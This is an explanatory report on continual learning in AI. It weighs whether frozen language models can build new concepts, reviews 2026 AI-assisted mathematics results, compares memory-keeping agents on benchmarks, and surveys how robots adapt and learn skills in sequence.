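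Reinforcement learning might produce this kind of learning. A model rewarded for solving problems at the end of very long attempts could learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers, try several explanations of the same idea, and notice when one isn't working and look for another. Jiang and colleagues' MineSweeper results give this some support, since their model did better with its own reflections in context than with a plain record of its attempts. The critic admitted that such learning could be messy and extremely inefficient, but added that human progress in linear algebra was too.

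The dispute would matter less in practice if another of the critic's replies is right. The critic said that automating AI research may need few wholly new concepts, because statistics, reinforcement learning and the other relevant fields are already well developed and models have trained on them. Byrnes made a similar point when another reader asked about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. The reader thought such tasks involve some learning, and that ten years earlier the same argument would have implied that a transformer could not do them. Byrnes replied that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of nonstop reading, could do the tasks by recombining what they already knew. If he is right, a frozen model could do a great deal of valuable work without "real" continual learning.

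Another reader shared Byrnes's doubts about learning purely in context, but said that relying on them had made his forecasts worse. He now leaned towards betting that occasional finetuning, or distilling a model's reasoning back into its weights, would be enough. On this view, the weights have to change, but existing methods could change them.

By the end of the main exchange, the critic was slightly less confident but still thought it plausible that some text could work for a near-future model. Byrnes still thought it impossible. By then they disagreed about what would happen in a particular experiment, which Byrnes said nobody had run.

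This test would be hard to run. Linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove a large part of modern science, while a looser one would leave the answer in the training data. Training only on text older than the subject would avoid leaks, but there is far less such text, so a failure might only show that the model was weak. It would be cleaner to invent a subject whose concepts build on one another in chains of known length, then measure how performance changes as the chains get longer. If Byrnes is right, performance should collapse beyond some length no matter how much the model writes.

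### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Byrnes could say at the time that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, a claim that was tested over the rest of the year.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, argues that every technique in the disproof already existed and that only the combination was new. That fits Byrnes's view that a model recombines what it already knows. Yet OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lists five later papers that build on the combination, including one showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

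The Unique Games proof, which OpenAI released on October 6, is harder to describe as recombination. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Proofs in this area often use a code, which spreads a solution over many symbols so that a few random checks can expose a false one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes texts from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was constructed recursively and differed from the long and short codes that specialists already used. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

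The model defined a code that was not in its training data, then proved theorems about it in a long argument. If its weights stayed fixed throughout, this is strong evidence against the view that a model can use only concepts already in its weights. But the code is one construction in a field whose vocabulary the model had learned in training. To learn linear algebra with fixed weights, a model would have to acquire dozens of concepts before it reached the first hard question.

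Moshkovitz also came close to running a small version of the textbook test. She found the paper unreadable without AI help, so she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the noise test guarantees. Aaronson quotes her as saying that Astra gave reasonable answers by combining claims from all over the paper. Astra had probably never trained on this code, but it could evidently work out some of the code's properties from a badly written description. She didn't report asking it to extend the theory, which Byrnes predicts a model could not do.

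The Unique Games proof was one of many. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. Their notes on originality vary from proof to proof. One paper showed that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It introduced a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Aaronson says that a faster method for multiplying matrices took a completely different approach from earlier ones.

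Some of the proofs also build on each other. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the same release. Leech and colleagues also found four papers that cite the zeta result. This is only a modest version of the growing tower that Byrnes describes, because one can use an earlier theorem as a premise without understanding its proof.

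When a reader pointed to an earlier AI system for proving theorems, Byrnes objected that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, to tell right from wrong, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. This objection is weaker against some later work. According to OpenAI's account of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached their answer after about 88 hours, and another model then took 17 more to put it into Lean. Checkers may still have played a large part in training. Mathematics also gives a model unusually clear signs of error, clearer than those the shipping firm's new employee can expect from the port office.

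Byrnes also allowed that language models might match what a sealed-off group of geniuses could do in a minute, but the October results took far more reasoning than that. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive service. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that a teacher speaks about 10 million tokens in a year. An average result therefore used about as many tokens as a teacher speaks in five weeks to two years, though parallel attempts may account for some of them. That is still far less than a century of work by a whole society.

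### Whether the weights changed during the proofs

This evidence counts against Byrnes only if the models' weights were frozen during the runs, which they probably were. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to one agent, which sounds like ordinary use of a trained model. But OpenAI did not say in its August or October announcement whether any weights changed during the runs. It did say in August that it tests its models on open problems during development, so different attempts may have used different versions. Discoveries by a released model would be stronger evidence, because developers normally freeze the weights of released models.

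The Navier–Stokes proof raises a different possibility, that a model learned from its users between versions. Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex software for months. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that anonymised data derived from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but adds that no evidence proves the private work trained this one. If it had, the knowledge would have entered the weights through periodic retraining, and the model would not have needed to learn while it ran.

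The same uncertainty affects the year's most impressive sequences of results. In August and October, OpenAI's models improved the lower bounds on how hard it is to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that the difficulty grows faster than any polynomial. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks after the 7/8 result on the zeta function.

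The companies may have changed their models between results, and people chose the problems and published the proofs. So this rapid series of discoveries, apparently building on one another, doesn't show how much a frozen model can accumulate by itself. To measure that, researchers would have to isolate one copy for several months with only its own papers, then compare its later work with that of an identical copy that starts each problem without them.

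## Tests of agents that keep written memories

Researchers have compared agents that keep notes with identical copies that start every task afresh, but only over dozens or hundreds of tasks, not over months. In nearly all these tests the models' weights are frozen, so any lasting change has to be in an external memory or a long context.

### How an agent learns through notes

The agent acts, receives feedback and writes a lesson to its external memory. When a similar task comes up, the agent or the software loads the lesson into the context before the agent acts again.

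Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored its skills as code. A language model wrote a short program for a task such as making a tool, and the agent ran it in the game. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), Voyager added a program to its library only after checking that it worked. It could then reuse the program instead of working out the task again.

Most later agents write their lessons in ordinary language, which covers more situations but is harder to check. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that chooses its own activities and keeps readable notes about them. Eko lost a skill when the matching technique was removed from its notes.

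In a database test from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), the same failure can lead an agent to write a good note or a bad one. The agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products, where electronics prices are in cents and all others are in dollars. Suppose it reports that a pair of headphones costs $4,999 and learns that this is wrong. If it looks again and writes, "Electronics prices are in cents, so divide by 100," the next question about electronics takes fewer queries.

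Suppose an agent learns that a database lists electronics prices in cents, and writes the note "Prices in this database are in cents." The note helps it answer the next electronics question correctly, but if staplers are listed in dollars, the agent will report stapler prices that are a hundred times too low. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad lessons like this harmed other tasks more than specific lessons did, and that narrowing their scope fixed many of them.

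Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not stop the agent from learning it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a bad rule, for example by dividing stapler prices by 100, and the run is recorded. When the agent later summarises its records, it can write the deleted rule again. The paper reports links between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than observing the cycle directly. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested the effect of bad records more directly. After the researchers added noise to a driving agent's starting memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

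Even the good note can go out of date. Halfway through the 40 database questions, Asawa and colleagues add a column of updated electronics prices and leave the old column in place. The agent's old query still runs without error but returns the wrong price.

### Telling learning from recall

An agent can recall a note perfectly and act no better for it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore proposes judging memory by its effect on later actions:

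Δ*P* = *P*(with accumulated memory) − *P*(after a reset)

Both terms measure the same system's performance on the same task. A rising score alone doesn't show that a system has learned, because later tasks may just be easier. A high score doesn't show it either, because a strong model that learns nothing can outscore a weaker one that improves, as Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the Berkeley benchmark.

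Asawa and colleagues divide this difference by the gap between the reset score and the maximum score. In the database test, a correct answer earns up to one point, with a deduction for each query used, and the maximum total is 40. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 with its history and 8.2 when reset before each question. It therefore gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 43.6%.

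The reset run leaves several other explanations open. Comparing the agent with a copy that has its full history in context tests whether the notes help more than simply having more text. Comparing it with a copy that searches a fixed set of documents tests whether the agent needed to accumulate anything during use. The copies should also get equal computation, since an agent that stops to reflect and search its notes spends longer on the problem.

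The order of tasks can also distort the result, because one early misleading task may spoil the notes the agent uses for every later task. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the order within each stage and average over five runs. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a task after histories chosen to help their performance and after histories chosen to hurt it.

The tasks in a test should share a structure that the model can learn as it works but could not have learned in training, such as the conventions of one particular database. Asawa doesn't string existing test problems together because they are designed to be independent, so solving one gives little help with the next.

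The hardest part of testing these agents is showing that a lesson is general. An agent can repeat a task it has already seen by recall alone, but solving a new variant or applying the lesson to a different kind of task requires more. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also recommends testing the same ability again after a delay and other work. If notes add 20 points to an agent's score at first and 5 points a month later, the agent has kept a quarter of the gain. When facts change, the test should record how quickly the agent notices and whether correcting its notes damages any that are still accurate.

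### Learning from customers

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether the feedback that agents get in ordinary work is enough to learn from. The agents attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times. Each task was a conversation with a simulated customer, and all the agents could search about 700 policy documents. The baseline agent kept nothing from one attempt to the next. The others wrote a rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that", and could search their rules later.

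One version of the memory agent learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The percentages below are averages over all four attempts.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 |

With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the rise, because the agent had the same tools on every attempt.

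One objection is that the agent received the answer and then took the same test again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also had each model read the other's notes. Mistral Large reached 28.9% using Sonnet 5's notes, well above its score with its own, and Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% using Mistral's. The notes therefore held information that another model could use, but the models were still tested on the same 97 tasks.

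Their data suggest that the lessons did not spread from task to task. Agents tried every task once before repeating any, so they reached the later tasks with notes from most of the earlier ones. Yet first attempts went about as well with memory as without. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a different rule. That is plausible, and it means the experiment shows that agents improved at recurring problems, not at banking in general.

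This is still useful to a firm whose customers keep asking the same things. But Tablan and colleagues were testing their own company's memory product, with one run per condition and perfectly reliable feedback. Even then, memory wasn't fully dependable, since Mistral Large with corrections repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

### Learning a hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench* is a better test of whether lessons carry over to new problems. Its six sequences cover the database, software repairs, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. Each has 12 to 120 different problems with a shared structure that the agent has to discover.

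The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, gained 25.4% of the available improvement over its own reset run. Claude Code with the same model gained 23.9%, and a version that kept a notepad gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1% and the notepad gained 7.8%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and was the most expensive system tested, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4.

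Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, and it did beat most of those they tested. But Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, matched plain context when both used GPT-5.4, at 20.2%. Asawa also concedes that the sequences were short enough to suit plain context. An employee's six months at the shipping firm would be much harder to handle that way.

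Memory helped most when useful evidence disappeared from view. In the radio test, transmitters fall silent for long periods, and the agent has to report every channel in use, including the silent ones. GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high with its full history as it did when reset. But in poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when reset before each hand, and only 115 with a notepad. The opponent changed style four times, so notes about one style may have misled the agent about the next.

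One agent lowered its forecast for a bed frame to about 230 sales a year because it thought its last forecast had been too high. After the next score, it concluded that this was too low and predicted a rise from 321 to 580. Asawa says a person would probably have settled in between, but the agent seemed to forget why it had lowered the number.

An agent in the disease test had the opposite problem. It had seen several relevant variables in earlier studies, but when a new study lacked them, it dismissed the patient groups they defined as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave the same survival estimate for 28 groups. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four conditions a note has to meet: it must survive, be retrieved, be used, and improve the result. Better storage would not have helped this agent, because it had decided its earlier evidence was irrelevant.

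#### Newer models

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests more recent models on 120 professional jobs, each with five linked assignments. In one job, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes from job to job.

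Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each and 47.7% when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 33.2% with feedback. Both developers have since released stronger models.

These scores are weak evidence about learning, because there was no comparison run with the agents' memories reset. Each failure also forfeits all later assignments, so an agent that learned nothing and passed 80% of the assignments it reached would complete only 54% overall. The effect of feedback is also hard to isolate, because the agents received a second chance along with it.

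### New domains and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that rewrite the text a model is given with methods that update its weights. Two of the methods, ACE and GEPA, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly revises the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

To test learning in new domains, the researchers trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. With GEPA, the model quickly gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A form of self-distillation that keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones was best at preserving all three skills.

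That caution was a handicap when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and tested the model on changed and unchanged facts, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matches the correct one. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did poorly on changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better, improving on changed facts without getting worse on unchanged ones. But it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

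The researchers conclude that text-based methods alone are not enough in most of these settings. Their results support this for a single set of instructions that the model keeps rewriting. An agent with a searchable store could instead keep its finance and biology notes separate, and add a dated correction without deleting anything. A larger model might also write better notes. In a test of linked tasks in a simulated Gmail, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but success was close to zero on ten-step chains.

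### Whether the gains keep growing

An agent whose only lasting memory is its notes will have to write and revise them many times during a job of several months. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that performance often rises and then falls as an agent keeps updating its notes. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with notes distilled from 8 examples, but 20% of the time with notes from 128 examples, which was no better than with no memory.

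They also gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% after ten rounds. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved could exaggerate the drop, but accuracy also fell in ten repeat runs on a larger set, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%. Because the solutions were correct, the drop came from rewriting the notes.

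In stronger models, this decline starts later or is milder, but it still occurs. In a longer test, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete any of their notes.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Choosing the best score afterwards makes the later fall look somewhat larger than it is, and Sonnet 5 kept nearly half its gain. Still, three of the four models ended up doing no better than if they had kept no notes.

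Keeping the original records helps. In a related test, agents that could choose what to store mostly kept raw examples, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tried a compromise in which the agent stores only records of what happened, writes advice for each task when it seems useful, and then discards it. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, after ten rounds of practice.

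| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| Raw records | 20.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Stored lessons | 18.9 | 34.0 | 46.7 |
| Records and stored lessons | 7.2 | 36.3 | 56.3 |
| Records and temporary advice | 30.6 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The agents had not practised on these tasks, so this is some of the clearest evidence that written experience can help with new problems of a familiar kind. The type of memory mattered a great deal, and the best type differed between models. Adding stored lessons to raw records made Llama-4-Scout perform worse than it did with no memory, but the same combination worked best for Gemma.

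Keeping raw records isn't a complete solution either, because they grow without limit. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that performance depends on whichever resource is scarcest: experience, storage, the amount the agent can read for each decision, or the computation spent on maintaining its notes. Gains would level off when one of these ran short and resume when it was expanded. The paper's main curves illustrate this hypothesis but are not measurements. One measured result is consistent with it. In a test of questions about long conversations, increasing the amount the system could read from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised its score by 0.9 points when it had stored an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it had stored all of it.

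How much storage an agent needs also depends on what it is learning. Suppose the shipping firm has *n* customers, and the agent must remember one unpredictable yes-or-no preference for each. To keep its error rate below *δ*, it needs at least

*n* [1 + *δ* log₂ *δ* + (1 − *δ*) log₂(1 − *δ*)]

bits of memory. With an error rate of 10%, that is about 531 bits for 1,000 customers and twice as many for 2,000. If most of the customers follow one rule, the agent can store the rule and a list of exceptions instead. That saves space only if the agent finds the right rule and doesn't lose the exceptions the next time it rewrites its notes.

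## Evidence from robots and simulated bodies

An agent can write down that a database lists prices in cents much more easily than it can write down how firmly to grip a wet glass or how far a worn elbow joint overshoots. If a robot has to learn such things on the job, notes may not be enough, so continual learning might be more necessary for a robot than for office software.

In *Evaluating Continual Learning on a Home Robot*, Powers, Gupta and Paxton (2023) argue that household robots need to keep learning after deployment. No two homes are the same, so training in controlled settings can't prepare a robot for everything people will ask of it. If a family buys a new oven, the robot has to learn to use it without losing its old skills. The robot also changes as its rubber fingertips wear smooth and its motors weaken. But a home is a bad place to practise, because a clumsy attempt can break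 something, and after the robot puts a bottle in the sink, somebody has to take it out before the next try.

Powers and colleagues gave a low-cost robot two demonstrations of each of four kitchen tasks, one task after another: putting a bottle in a sink, taking it out, opening an oven and closing it. Their software keeps skills in separate modules and adds a module when it predicts that the existing ones will perform badly. They report that it forgot less than two older methods and made more use of what it had learned in earlier tasks. So a real robot can learn tasks in sequence from very little data. But it didn't need to learn these tasks after deployment, because a developer could have included ovens and bottles in the original training. The argument that advanced AI needs to keep learning after deployment depends on things that nobody could have included.

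### From simulation to a real robot

Physical experience takes a lot of time and equipment to collect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a model for controlling robots, took 13 robots and 17 months. In simulation, thousands of copies of a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

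Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then using it on a real robot. The simulation never matches the real world exactly, because real motors respond late, surfaces grip unevenly, and camera images differ from computer graphics.

Domain randomisation addresses the mismatch between simulation and reality by randomly varying properties such as mass, friction, motor delay and lighting in each simulated attempt. A policy that works across all these variations has a good chance of working in a real room where nobody has measured those properties. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

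A policy that has to work everywhere may do less well in any one place. For example, if a gripper lifts cartons weighing between one and five kilograms and can't tell how heavy each one is, it has to squeeze every carton hard enough to hold the heaviest, and may crush the lightest. He and Xu similarly say that training for the worst case helps when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

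Randomisation also can't make up for a simulator that is wrong in some basic way. In 2018 Tan and colleagues had to improve the simulated model of a four-legged robot's motors before its gait would transfer to the real robot. Skills that rely on touch are even harder to transfer, because simulators model contact poorly.

A little real experience can close much of the gap that remains after training in simulation. One grasping system succeeded on 70% of real attempts when trained only in simulation, and on 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. That result was comparable to an earlier system's after training on 580,000 real grasps. But a developer could collect those 5,000 grasps before release and then freeze the weights.

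The evidence on transfer is less solid than these figures suggest. He and Xu graded the main claim in each of 185 papers. Most of the papers isolated what had transferred, but only 15 also reported how much their results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications.

### Inferring conditions from recent movement

A robot doesn't need a compromise policy if it can tell what conditions it is in. Rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, gives a walking robot this ability in four steps:

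1. Software creates many simulated robots with different loads, motor strengths and floors.
2. One network receives the true values of these properties and compresses them into a short list of numbers, the "extrinsics". The walking policy receives the extrinsics along with the robot's sensor readings, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
3. A real robot has no direct reading of its floor's friction. The developers therefore train another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the extrinsics from the robot's recent readings and actions. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
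4. On the real robot, the adaptation module keeps revising its estimate and the policy acts on the latest one. The weights of both stay frozen.

A small example shows why recent movement is informative. Suppose a wheeled robot's speed changes at each step by

change = *k* × command − *f*

where *k* is the strength of its motor and *f* is the drag of the floor. A command of 2 has just produced a change of 0.7, and a command of 3 a change of 1.2. Only *k* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3 fit both. To speed up by 1.0, the robot should therefore send a command of 2.6. The adaptation module doesn't solve equations like this, but training teaches it to extract the same kind of information. On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, adaptation took a fraction of a second, according to He and Xu.

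This is a good answer to the argument from wear. A motor that has lost a tenth of its strength over a year moves the leg the same way as one that was equally weak when new. The robot only has to infer the motor's current strength, which it can do from its last few steps. A heavier load or a wet floor is no harder to handle, if the simulation included similar conditions.

The method can't adapt to a change that doesn't show up in the robot's recent movement. A robot that slips on a loose hallway tile today will slip on it again tomorrow, because the first slip will have dropped out of its history. The method may also fail if a fault is far outside the simulated range, such as a missing foot. Estimating friction also won't teach a walking policy a new task, such as opening an oven.

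A longer history helps with changes that take longer to show. He and Xu describe a transformer that read a history of observations and actions to control a humanoid robot walking outdoors, and it handled disturbances with no change to its weights. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand and the AdA agent adapted in the same way. In all these cases the learning is in the activations or the context, so it doesn't last. Saving the estimates overnight would shorten the robot's adjustment in the morning by only a second or so.

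### Learning skills in sequence

New skills need something more, and two simulated benchmarks test how well robots can acquire them one after another. In Continual World, which Wołczyk and colleagues introduced in 2021, a robot arm learns ten tasks by reinforcement learning, such as hammering a nail and closing a window. A longer version goes through the ten tasks twice. The benchmark measures transfer to a new task as

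transfer = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

where *A* is the arm's average success rate while it learns the task and *B* is the average for a network that starts from scratch. If *A* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5, transfer is 0.2. A negative score means that earlier learning got in the way. PackNet, which reserves some of the weights for each task, did best overall. Several other methods nearly eliminated forgetting but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network.

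In LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark, a simulated robot arm learns from recorded demonstrations. Its four most widely used suites have ten tasks each. One suite mainly varies the positions of objects, another the objects themselves, and a third the goal, while the fourth mixes longer tasks. In the original experiments, plain sequential training learned new tasks better than methods designed for continual learning.

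Researchers using LIBERO usually measure forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate between when the robot has just learned it and after it learns each later task. If a robot opens a drawer 90% of the time just after learning to do so, 80% after learning a second task and 60% after a third, the drops are 10 and 30 percentage points, so forgetting is 0.20.

#### Pretrained models

Much of the early work used small networks trained from scratch. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers build these models on networks already trained on pictures and text from the internet, then usually train them on recordings of many robots.

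Pretrained vision-language-action models can forget much less than smaller networks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two of them, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with three smaller networks on LIBERO. When training replayed 20% of the data from each earlier task, average forgetting was −0.02 for π0 and 0.03 for GR00T, against 0.13 to 0.25 for the small networks. With 2% replay, it was 0.1 to 0.2 for the large models and 0.4 to 0.5 for the small ones. The paper describes forgetting with so little replay as often zero, which understates the large models' averages.

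Without replay, the large models also forgot badly, with forgetting scores between 0.56 and 0.76 on the two suites tested. Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped. But when π0 was retrained on an old task, it returned to its best performance in at most about a tenth of the original training steps. In three of the four suites, a small network took longer to relearn the task than to learn it the first time.

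*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports another simulated test, in which a model's success rate on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after it learned just two block-stacking tasks. The rate fell to zero on six of the earlier tasks. Adding the robot's own recorded attempts at the old tasks to the training data reduced the forgetting, much as language models can protect old skills by generating their own practice text.

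Reinforcement learning may make replay unnecessary. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on one LIBERO task after another by trial and error, with no demonstrations and no access to earlier tasks. They trained only LoRA adapters. On the suite that varies object positions, average success rose from about 57% to 81%, close to the 86% the model reached when trained on all the tasks together. Forgetting stayed below 2 percentage points on all three suites tested. The model also got slightly better at tasks it had never practised.

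Removing any part of the recipe ruined it:

| Training | Average success at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Small network | 13.1 | 11.4 |

The small network's average success dropped by nearly 54 points from where it began, but its forgetting looks mild because the measure includes only what a network loses after training on a task.

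These results explain why the two LIBERO experiments seem to disagree about replay. In the first, the models learned by imitation, which Hu and colleagues also found destructive without replay. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone still causes catastrophic forgetting in models that answer questions about images.

This training method would be hard to use in a home kitchen. Hu and colleagues mention 50,000 training attempts, which at a minute each would take about 35 days of nonstop work. The simulator also reset the scene for every attempt and checked whether it had succeeded.

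#### Old skills in new conditions

Forgetting scores near zero can also hide a serious loss. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the π0 experiment with replay and got the same good results. They then tested the old tasks under seven kinds of change, including a moved camera, a different layout, new lighting and a different starting position for the arm. On three suites, forgetting averaged between 0.40 and 0.48, and success often fell to about zero after the model had learned only one or two more tasks. On the fourth suite, forgetting averaged 0.16.

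A likely reason is that the replayed examples all came from the original conditions, so they protected the skill only there. A simple readout trained on the changed scenes could still recover much of the information about where the gripper and the object were, but one trained on the original scenes could not. Later training had apparently changed how the model represented unfamiliar scenes.

This loss of flexibility matters more for a home robot than the headline scores do. A robot that learns to load a new dishwasher might still stack plates perfectly in the developer's test kitchen but fail to in a home where someone has moved the table. Ruiz and colleagues tested only π0, trained by imitation. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and their model improved on tasks it hadn't practised. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve more flexibility, but Hu and colleagues didn't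 run the test that Ruiz and colleagues did.

### Practice on real robots

The best evidence that a robot can improve through its own work comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model and RECAP, a method for training it on its own attempts as well as on demonstrations.

The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of one type of task, such as making espresso. It then practises, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.

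A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point and a failure costs a great many, so a value of −100 means that about 100 steps remain. RECAP judges a stretch of behaviour by its advantage:

advantage = reward during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value of a half-folded shirt is −100. If the robot works for 50 steps and reaches a state worth −40, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If it instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and reaches a state worth −80, the advantage is −30.

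The software labels an action positive if its advantage passes a threshold for that task, and negative otherwise. It always labels human corrections positive. The model then trains on all the data, with the label as part of its input. When the robot goes back to work, the software gives the model the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets the model learn from failures without copying them.

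The robots folded eleven kinds of laundry, made drinks with a professional espresso machine, and assembled cardboard boxes for packaging in a factory. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, the robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

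The robots needed surprisingly little experience to improve. In the simplest laundry task, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections per round. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled by the end of the second. In another test, the task was to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the success rate was 97%. At 200 seconds per attempt, the two rounds would take about 67 hours.

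RECAP makes lasting changes to the model's weights using experience from real tasks, but the robot doesn't learn as it works. The developer collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model, and sends the new version back to the robot. Each round starts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data gathered for that task so far, to avoid drift over repeated updates. RECAP is therefore closer to fast periodic retraining than to an employee who improves from day to day. It also avoids much of the problem of forgetting, since no model goes through a long chain of updates.

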